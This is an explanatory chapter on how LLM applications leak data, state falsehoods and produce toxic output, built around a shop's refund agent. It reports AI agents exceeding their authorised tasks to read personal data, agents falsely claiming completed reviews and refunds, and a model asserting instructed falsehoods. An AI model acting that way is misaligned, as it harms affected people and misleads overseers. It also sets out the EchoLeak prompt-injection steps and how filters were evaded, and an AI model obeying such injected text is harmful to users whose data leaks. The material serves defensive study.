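A larger case became public on 15 October 2026, when India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, said that several AI developers had voluntarily reported incidents to it. During research and evaluation runs on the open internet, their agents had reached live systems at Indian organisations and read personal data and confidential business records. The agents used credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed in application configurations, public code and overly permissive cloud accounts. CERT-In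 said the agents had gone beyond what their assigned tasks authorised. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) describes the case, drawing on reports by TechCrunch and The Hindu.

TechCrunch noted that CERT-In did not describe any break-in through software flaws. The agents seem to have used access that was already exposed, which any attacker could have found. But CERT-In said that AI exploited such weaknesses "faster, more exhaustively and at greater scale than human attackers", and that the affected organisations could not have detected the access on their own. CERT-In did not name the developers or the organisations, and the news reports give no count of either, so the disclosure can't show how often agents do this.

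The Indian organisations hadn't deployed these agents. A company that never uses AI can still lose data to someone else's agent, and its best protection is to find and remove its exposed credentials.

### Prompt injection and EchoLeak

Prompt injection can let an outsider obtain private data without a login to the system that holds it. The outsider plants instructions in an email, web page or document, and if the model follows them, it uses the application's existing access.

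The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security researchers Aim Labs made public in June 2025. Security databases list it as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. An attacker could extract private data by sending a single email, without the employee clicking anything (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). The attack had four main steps.

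1. An outsider sends an employee an email containing text meant for the model.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot's search puts internal documents into the context, and the outsider's email along with them.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email and writes private information from the context into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's screen loads the image automatically. The request carries the information out through a Microsoft service to the attacker.

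Microsoft defended several of these points with a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a security policy that limited which sites the page could load content from. Aim Labs got past all three. It worded the email so that the classifier missed it and wrote the link in a form that the filter didn't remove. It then used a Microsoft address that the policy allowed, and the service at that address fetched the outside content.

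Copilot also follows each employee's permissions. In EchoLeak, the outsider exploited the employee's own right to read every document in the context, so permission-aware search would not have stopped the attack. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* nonetheless describes EchoLeak as a way around those permissions. The researchers argued that an email from an outsider "should not be able to relate to privileged data", a rule that would limit what may share a context, whereas permissions only control who may open a file.

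Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. EchoLeak shows that such a theft was possible in a widely used product, but not that anyone lost data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own side, so customers had nothing to install, but they also had no way to repair it themselves in the months before the fix.

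Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about LLM security, uses "lethal trifecta" to describe the three conditions behind EchoLeak and a dozen similar attacks: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. Each is fairly harmless by itself. An assistant that reads only documents written by trusted staff is exposed to little untrusted content. A program that reads strangers' emails but can output only one of six labels has almost no way to send data out.

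The refund agent has all three, since it can look up any order, read emails from anyone and send email. An attacker could get it to put other customers' details in its reply, without needing to hide them in an image address. The shop can't remove any of the three completely and still have a refund agent, but it can limit each one. Designers have also worked out ways to keep untrusted text away from powerful tools.

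Relying on a classifier instead would be a mistake. Microsoft's classifier presumably caught some attacks, but an attacker can keep rewording an email until one version passes. The definition of an outward channel should also be broad, because data left through an image in EchoLeak and can leave in a similar way through a web search or a link preview.

### Data the application creates

An LLM application also makes new copies of the data it handles. The most obvious are logs, which often hold every context in full. Two other kinds are easier to miss.

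A document search usually stores each passage's embedding next to a copy of the passage. Even without the copy, someone who obtains the embedding and can run the same embedding model can often reconstruct much of a short text. An index of customer emails therefore needs the same protection as the emails. If a company deletes an email from its inbox but not from the index, the search can still return it.

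Some agents also save notes from conversations, and the code adds these to later contexts. The refund agent might record that a customer's parcels should go to a neighbour because she is in hospital until March. The note saves her from explaining this twice, but it is also a new health record that nobody at the shop decided to create. If the memory isn't separated by customer, the agent can include the note in a reply to someone else. The agent can also save an injected instruction to memory, where it can affect later conversations after the original email has gone.

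Abandoned systems keep such data too. The intruder at NEAR AI reached 18 agents on a legacy deployment and retrieved chat histories, settings and logs.

### Controls on data and their limits

The easiest control is minimisation, which means sending the model only what the task needs. The agent needed the item, price, delivery date and any earlier refunds to decide on the kettle refund, but not the customer's address. If the lookup tool had left out her name and address, they would not have entered any of the four contexts from the order record, and ordinary code could have added her name to the reply afterwards. Minimisation works against every route in which data passes through a context, whatever the cause of the leak.

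Its main limit is that the shop can't choose what customers write. An email about a broken kettle may include a phone number, a diagnosis or a photo of a bank card. Also, the agent is useful partly because it can handle unexpected cases, and some of those need a field the shop removed.

Redaction prevents some of this exposure. Software searches the text for sensitive items and replaces them with placeholders before the text leaves the company, then restores the real values if the reply needs them. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, argues that companies should stop secrets on the employee's laptop, before any model receives them, and calls zero retention "a promise, not a control". McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software for this, but the argument is sound because a key that never reaches the provider can't be stolen there.

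Redaction works best on data with a regular format, such as card numbers and access keys. It is much less dependable on ordinary prose. For example, a customer can reveal her address by mentioning that she lives above the only bakery in her village. Even software that catches 99% of names would miss about 50 a month if the shop handles 5,000 emails with one name in each. Stricter settings catch more names but also start removing order numbers, which the agent needs to do its job.

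Contracts govern how providers handle the data that still has to go out. The terms on training and on storage are separate, and customers often confuse them. On OpenRouter, turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on customers' data, but not those that only store it. To exclude providers that may store data, developers have to set a second option, or a third that restricts requests to zero-retention endpoints. A good contract also specifies whether the provider may forward prompts and how soon it must report a breach.

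A contract gives the shop legal rights against one company, but it can't physically prevent copying. China's rules on generative AI forbid providers from unlawfully keeping usage records that identify a user or unlawfully giving users' records to others, but they cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Dragos advises customers to choose their upstream providers themselves, check that privacy settings change where requests go, and avoid reseller marketplaces. Buying directly from the company that runs the model leaves the fewest places where data can leak, although that company can still suffer a breach.

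A deployer can avoid outside providers by running a model on its own machines. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists costs $6,950, but Dragos thinks that for most teams, self-hosting makes sense only for their most sensitive work. A self-hosted model can still leak data in several ways, such as by repeating the contents of a payroll file or following instructions in a hostile email.

The shop can copy Dragos's method on a small scale to detect leaks. It might add an invented customer with an email address used nowhere else, and treat any message to that address as an incident. As in the Dragos study, the absence of messages would be only weak evidence that no data had leaked.

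Deleting data limits how much a future breach can expose. Complete deletion has to include the original record, the search index and its embeddings, the agent's memory, the logs, the backups and the provider's copies. The shop needs a list of these places before a customer asks it to erase her data, because nobody is likely to compile one correctly afterwards.

Deleting data doesn't remove copies that somebody has already taken, but revoking a leaked credential makes the stolen copy useless. After the MiniMax notice, the reseller Atlas Cloud told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three MiniMax models as exposed and to revoke whatever had leaked. The shop can't revoke a customer's home address, so it has more reason to keep the address out of the context.

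## How false output arises and causes harm

An agent that keeps data private can still cost a customer money by telling him something false. The refund agent invented a plausible 60-day limit for the toaster, and only someone who knew that the real limit is 30 days could have spotted the mistake.

### Why a model trained on true text still makes errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical explanation of hallucination that many researchers have since built on or disputed. The explanation follows the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model to give useful answers, often by rewarding good ones.

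False statements in the training text cause errors, but Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model would make errors even if all the text were true. Their proof compares producing a true statement with the easier job of recognising one.

1. Mix true statements with an equal number of plausible false ones, picked at random.
2. Use the model to sort them. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements.
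3. Count the sorting mistakes. Each one means that the model gave too much probability to a false statement or too little to a true one, and both kinds of mistake go with producing more false statements.

The result is a lower limit on the model's errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ

The two subtracted terms are usually small. A person's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so for birthdays the ratio is well under 1%. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies at that threshold, and pretraining pushes it towards zero.

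A model can fail to tell true statements from false ones because it is badly suited to the task. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. One likely reason is that it receives tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and counted correctly.

Sorting also fails on facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling rules, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Unlike Einstein's birthday, which appears in many documents, a stranger's may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of facts that appear exactly once to estimate how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

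That figure holds only for a very large training set, because the full theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this term is about 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed error rate from 20% to about 8%. With 100 million, the guaranteed rate is about 18%.

Like a stranger's birthday, the shop's returns limit can't be worked out from a general rule and appears in few documents. But many other shops' policies are online, and 60 days is a common limit, so it is a likely guess for a model that hasn't looked up the shop's policy.

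Hallucination can still be avoided. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, output "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Their lower limit on hallucination applies to pretrained models, whose probabilities follow the frequencies in their training text.

### Why tests reward guessing

Developers could use post-training to teach models to abstain, but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and nothing if it abstains. Developers who want high scores therefore tend to end up with models that guess.

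The researchers propose that each test should state a confidence level, t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, because it gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 70% it would lose 0.2 points, so it should abstain.

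The shop can use the same rule to decide how cautious its agent should be. If a wrong answer about returns costs nine times as much as a right one saves, the agent should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. That likelihood is hard to estimate. A pretrained model's probabilities often match its accuracy quite well, but post-training can spoil the match, and the shop rents a post-trained model.

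### Objections and later experiments

Kalai and colleagues name two causes of false output, missing knowledge and rewarded guessing, but don't measure how much each contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points this out and sets up an experiment to separate the two causes. It compares questions about obscure but real subjects with questions that have no answer. A model has about equally little information for both kinds of question, but they call for different honest answers.

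The argument about tests is also stronger for some tests than for others. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that even a random guess is sometimes right on a multiple-choice question. On an open question, such as the title of a stranger's dissertation, guessing helps only if the model has at least a little relevant information.

*Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version of the theorem, by Kalai and Vempala, in which the error term grows with the size of the training text. So for a large enough body of text, that version guarantees nothing without an added assumption about the probabilities of unseen statements.

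Like benchmarks, human feedback encourages models to guess. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and developers train models on those preferences.

Still, training experiments suggest that developers can reduce guessing by changing the rewards. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments don't prove that benchmark scores caused the guessing.

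The balance can also shift from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. It also follows system instructions to assert something false that seems low in harm more often than other recent Claude models do. If the shop instructed such a model to blame every late parcel on the courier, the model might well comply, and the shop would be at fault for the false statement.

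### How often models get things wrong

An LLM application can be wrong about the world, about a document in its context or about its own actions, and each kind of error needs different tests.

To test claims about the world, evaluators ask factual questions and supply no documents. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall result on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis updated in October 2026. It answered 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score appears to subtract wrong answers from right ones, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. If so, Fable 5.2 got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%.

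Errors about a supplied document are harder to excuse, because the right answer is in the context. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) found that models asked to summarise a document still frequently add unsupported claims or contradict it. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means adding retrieved documents to the context.) *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates of these errors for a selection of models, from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. Newer models have replaced all of these and may well have lower rates. In its version of a legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination about the source documents, even if it passes every other criterion.

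An agent's false reports about its own work matter most to a company that lets agents run unsupervised. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service. The files fitted into every model's context, and nobody sabotaged the tools. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Even by that generous standard, agents left files unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap in its final report. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

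Customer service agents can also claim to have completed tasks when they haven't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated conversations in which agents handled requests such as refunds and flight changes. In one, the agent told a customer it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. Advani counted such false claims in 47% of the failed retail conversations and 45% of the failed airline ones, but in only 3% of the failed telecom ones, where the simulated customer could check the result.

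In retail, most conversations succeeded, so 47% of failures is about 10% of all conversations. The true figure may be a little lower, because Advani's software looked for phrases such as "successfully" in the closing messages of failed conversations and could have counted an agent that took the wrong action but reported it truthfully. People who checked a sample of 200 agreed with the software 91.5% of the time. The study also used older models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

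### Why the rates can't be compared

The measured rate of misleading reports from Claude Fable 5 depends heavily on the test. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's reading of Anthropic's documentation, gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Fable 5, against 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of 100 runs. The two figures for Fable 5 can both be right because the tests used different tasks and different definitions of a misleading report.

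The choice of denominator matters just as much. The same file reviews were misleading in 80% of incomplete runs, or 55% of all runs, or 36% if only explicit false claims of a complete review are counted. Artificial Analysis defines its hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers that were not correct, so a model that declined every question would score 0%. Fable 5.2 got only 12% of the questions wrong, but its hallucination rate is roughly 57% (12 out of 21). Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8%, presumably because it declines most of what it can't answer.

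Test questions also change. In version 1.1, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed.

The shop therefore cannot use any published rate to predict how often its agent will misquote the returns policy, so it has to measure that on its own past emails.

### Who pays for a false statement

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. The airline refused the request because its policy did not cover applications made after the trip.

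In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Such a claim succeeds if a company owes the customer a duty of care, carelessly makes a false or misleading statement, and the customer reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result.

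Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

The decision is well known, but its reach is limited. Business Law Today notes that it comes from a tribunal rather than a court. Air Canada also cited its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a suitable clause could have protected the airline. The decision also doesn't establish that an LLM was involved. The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of that month. An employee may have written the false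 answer as fixed text.

If a court applied the same reasoning to the toaster, it would matter when the customer asked. He asked seven weeks after delivery, when his right to return it had already expired, so the false answer cost him little more than postage. If he had asked on day 20, the agent's answer might have led him to wait until day 40 and lose the price of the toaster.

### Invented citations in courts and consultancy

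Professionals who submit false output under their own names have paid much more. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the citations, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a false opinion.

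Penalties can be much heavier. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a case that a judge ended as a sanction for a lawyer's false citations. The lawyer then had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a case in which the invented material was police testimony.

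Charlotin's database of hallucinations in legal filings held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it misses hallucinations that no judge noticed. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

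The quarterly count of cases fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. He may be right about the trend, but the latest counts are probably too low because cases reach the database late. On 17 May, the database held 1,455 cases. The November figures imply that about 1,406 cases date from before April, which would leave only about 49 for the first half of the second quarter. The count for that quarter is now 435.

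In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to Australia's employment department that cited nonexistent academic works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after publication. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed that its team had used an LLM. The department said that the recommendations had not changed, but it had paid for research that readers could not fully check.

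### Looking up the policy

The most common control is to make the model answer from documents instead of its training. In the kettle case, the agent searched the shop's policies before it replied. If it skipped that step for the toaster, the shop's code could block any reply about returns until a policy search had run.

Retrieval reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that search real documents. The search may find the wrong passage, or none. Kalai and colleagues point out that training on ordinary tests still rewards a model for guessing when a search fails.

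The shop can also require each reply to cite the passage behind it, so that an employee or a customer can check it. But a false answer can include a correct citation, as the Air Canada chatbot's reply did with its link. Legal briefs have the same problem. Hicks lists four mistakes in them and the check that catches each one, and all four mistakes have counterparts at the shop.

| Mistake in a legal brief | What catches it | Counterpart at the shop |
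|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A lookup in a database of real cases | The 60-day limit, which is in no document |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the case | The agent quotes the rule on faulty goods for a toaster that works |
| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, which tracks later rulings | The search returns last year's policy |
| The argument hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | The reply is accurate but offers a refund the shop doesn't owe |

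A lookup catches only the invented case, and it is the easiest of the four checks to automate.

### Checking replies automatically

In the toaster example, a simple program could compare every number in the reply with the numbers in the retrieved policy. It would find 60 in the reply but not in the policy, and hold the email. But it would pass "you have 30 days from the day you open the box", which has the right number but the wrong starting date. It would also pass "yes, you can still return it", which contains no number.

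A second LLM can compare meanings instead of numbers, but it also makes mistakes. Advani tested how well five models could judge whether an agent had really completed its task. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. None of the models scored above 0.65, even with the full task description, because confident closing messages misled them. A much simpler program that counts words and phrases scored 0.83 on tasks that were new to it.

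These were judgments about completed actions, and a judge given the policy passage may do better on a single sentence about returns. The shop doesn't need a judge to check the agent's claims about its own actions. Before sending an email that promises a refund, the code can check for the payment company's confirmation and hold the email if there is none.

### Letting the agent decline

The shop can instruct the agent to pass a question to staff when the policy doesn't clearly answer it. The shop can't retrain a rented model to abstain, but *I-CALM* (2026) studies ways to encourage abstention without changing the model.

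Every question the agent declines takes up staff time and makes a customer wait. Declining also works only when the agent has some sign that its answer may be wrong. If it misreads the policy with high confidence, it will answer anyway. The shop should therefore test the instruction on questions its documents don't cover.

### Taking the answer away from the model

The shop can answer common policy questions with prewritten text instead of generated answers. The model only has to recognise that the customer is asking about a return. Code then takes the delivery date from the order record, finds that 49 days have passed, which exceeds the 30-day limit, and inserts a paragraph that an employee wrote. The model can still add an apology, but its output doesn't affect the return limit.

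This is probably the best control for the returns policy, because the rule is short and customers ask about it constantly. It fails if the model miscategorizes the question, for example by treating a complaint about a faulty toaster as a change of mind. It also doesn't help with unusual questions, such as whether a gift can go back without a receipt, and somebody has to keep the text up to date. If Air Canada's chatbot did use a written answer, the airline lost its case because of this kind of control.

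### Having a person read the reply

An employee who knows the policy can catch mistakes that get past the other controls. At 5,000 emails a month and two minutes each, reading every reply would take about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. The shop could instead have staff read only replies that mention returns or warranties without using a fixed paragraph.

Checking a random sample takes even less work, but it mostly measures errors rather than preventing them. If 1% of replies are wrong and an employee reads 200 of the 5,000, she'll find about two mistakes, and customers will receive the other 48.

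Review also depends on what the reviewer can see, and people come to trust a system that is usually right. The lawyers in *Mata* and the consultants at Deloitte were supposed to check their own work, and in both cases somebody outside the firm found the errors. An employee who sees only "you have 60 days to return it" has little reason to question it. If the screen shows the policy passage and the delivery date next to the draft, she can check the draft against them in a few seconds.

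## How toxic output arises and how filters work

An employee can check a reply about returns against the returns policy. Toxic output is harder to check because the same words may be acceptable in one application but not in another.

A standard list of banned words won't work for every application, so the deployer has to write down what its application may discuss, with whom and for what purpose. A nurse who asks a medical tool how much paracetamol is dangerous needs a number, but a children's tutor that gets the same question should probably send the child to an adult. A moderation tool, which helps staff decide what to remove from a website, has to read slurs and often quote them. If a customer reports that the courier shouted an insult at her, the refund agent should pass her exact words to staff but never use the insult in a reply.

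### Where toxic output comes from

Language models can produce abusive text because they learn from web text, which contains a lot of it. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues tested this with *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings taken from web pages. They found that models at the time could turn even harmless-looking openings into toxic text. Those models lacked the post-training that current chat models get, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

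Developers can filter toxic text out of the training data, but the filters also remove harmless writing. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that these filters disproportionately remove African American English, which makes up as little as 0.007% of the documents in some major training sets. A model trained on no abusive text would also be bad at recognising abuse.

Users can also steer a model towards toxic output. Some do it deliberately, for example by asking for a slur as a line in a play. The customer who raged about the courier did it by accident when the agent matched his tone.

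Safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation. After 200 messages, the system instructions are a small part of the context, and the model's earlier replies influence its next one. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges. The refund agent usually answers a single email, so this weakening matters much less for the shop than for a company running a companion chatbot.

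The remaining sources are changed system instructions and retrieved content. Both contributed to the best-known case of toxic output.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly from its own account on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed Grok's instructions, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

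xAI's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes, says that a code update on 7 July brought back a set of old instructions. These changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. As The Decoder explains, they led it to mirror the tone and context of what it read, even when that was extremist. The posts supplied the hatred and the instructions made Grok copy it. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the account's chatbot off.

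xAI's first response, in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), was that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. That suggests nothing effective had been checking the posts until then. It later removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system instructions.

Two months earlier, in May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in conversations, and xAI blamed an employee who had changed the system instructions without authorisation. The company promised to prevent unauthorised changes, publish the instructions and monitor Grok constantly, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. After the July posts, a task force wrote to ask which of these safeguards xAI had introduced (office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI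 re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

Even if xAI had introduced them all, a rule about who may edit the instructions might not have helped, because a code update changed the instructions in July. The shop can guard against this by saving the complete context for a few test emails before and after each release and comparing the two. Comparing only the instructions file isn't enough, since the code may add to the instructions.

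### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the fullest account of what failed. It cites an estimate by the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children.

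xAI had filters on both requests and results, including classifiers that checked for key words such as "child". Users got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". xAI's own privacy assessment had considered that Grok might occasionally produce such images and rated the risk as low. It had not considered that large numbers of people would ask for them. The companies then made the following changes.

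| Date | What X and xAI did |
|---|---|
| 23–24 December 2025 | Added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's |
| 28 December | Began investigating and searching for offending images |
| 8 January 2026 | Blocked such requests to the public Grok account and limited its image tool to paying subscribers |
| 14 January | Extended the block to Grok's other versions |
| By June | Improved detection of requests to remove clothing and of pictures of minors, and began testing a filter that considers a request's context |

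X told Canada's privacy commissioner that violations had fallen by about half, but didn't say how many there had been. xAI gave no figures for its separate app. In June 2026 the commissioner concluded that the companies had broken privacy law and had not shown that their new safeguards worked, and recommended suspending the image tool until they could show this. The companies disagreed and kept the tool running, but agreed to quarterly reports and outside audits. The commissioner has no power to order anything more (*Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, news release, 2026).

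Other regulators have been slower. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X in January and decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. By October it was still deciding whether X had met its duties on illegal content (The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026)). The European Commission's investigation is also open. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service, and that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok.

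xAI treated a new way to reach an existing model as if it carried no new risk. The public account used the same image generator as the app, but it posted the results where anyone could see them. The shop could easily make the same mistake, even though its agent doesn't make images.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They allege that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence, including mass shootings (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They also say it coached people to kill themselves. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents or friends (AsiaOne,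 *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026).

The suits rely on consumer protection law, and a central claim is that OpenAI misled people about how safe ChatGPT was. The states want courts to order changes to the product and award penalties and damages (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. AsiaOne notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate that version. The states say it's far from clear that the current version is safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense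 Media found that some of that version's protections didn't work as intended.

OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. A filter for slurs would miss the kind of harm they describe, because a reply that agrees with a delusion can be polite in every sentence, and the harm may only be visible across weeks of messages.

### The layers of control

The provider's post-training is usually the first layer. It rewards the model for refusing some requests and for staying civil, and the shop cannot change the result. The shop's own system instructions come next, such as "do not comment on anyone's nationality". They take little effort to add, but the model may not follow them.

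A guard model is a separate classifier that checks an LLM's input or output and can block it. Checking input can stop a hostile request before the main model runs, while checking output can catch a toxic reply whatever its cause, including a faulty instruction that nobody noticed. If the shop can run only one check, it should probably check output, because an angry email does no harm until the agent repeats its contents to someone. A guard model checks only text, so it won't detect a double refund, which requires an alert on the agent's actions.

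Age limits can keep some content from children only if the company knows which users are children. OpenAI requires users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they're under 18, but Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media doubts that it knows which users are minors. In the UK, Ofcom found that some X users who hadn't verified their age could still reach pornography. X has since changed its systems.

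User reports catch toxic output that the other layers miss, but only after someone has seen it. X users were the first to spot Grok's problem in May 2025. The shop could put a "report this reply" link in its emails, although a customer who receives a slur will probably complain without one.

### How a guard model scores a message

A typical guard model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each kind of content, such as hate or sexual material. Some guards are LLMs that output "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score. The deployer chooses a threshold, and ordinary code blocks text that scores above it or holds the text for a person to review.

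Suppose the shop's guard scores the reply with the courier slur at 0.97, an ordinary apology at 0.01, and a reply about a boning knife that "cuts through flesh easily" at 0.60. A threshold of 0.5 holds both the slur reply and the knife reply. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would let the knife reply through, but also a sneering reply that contains no rude words and scores 0.7.

If the scores were accurate probabilities, the shop could calculate the best threshold. Let p be the probability that a reply is toxic, M the cost of sending a toxic reply and F the cost of holding a harmless one. Holding the reply is worthwhile when

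p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equally p > F/(F + M)

If a toxic reply is 49 times as bad for the shop as a needless delay, the shop should hold any reply with more than a 2% chance of being toxic. Guard scores often aren't accurate probabilities, though, so the shop would score a few hundred of its past replies, along with some toxic ones written by staff, and count how many toxic and harmless replies each threshold would hold. It can also set a different threshold for each kind of content. The values of M and F are still somebody's judgement, which is why Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, describes a threshold as a human policy that only seems neutral.

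### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an application handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are toxic. Its filter catches 95% of the toxic messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
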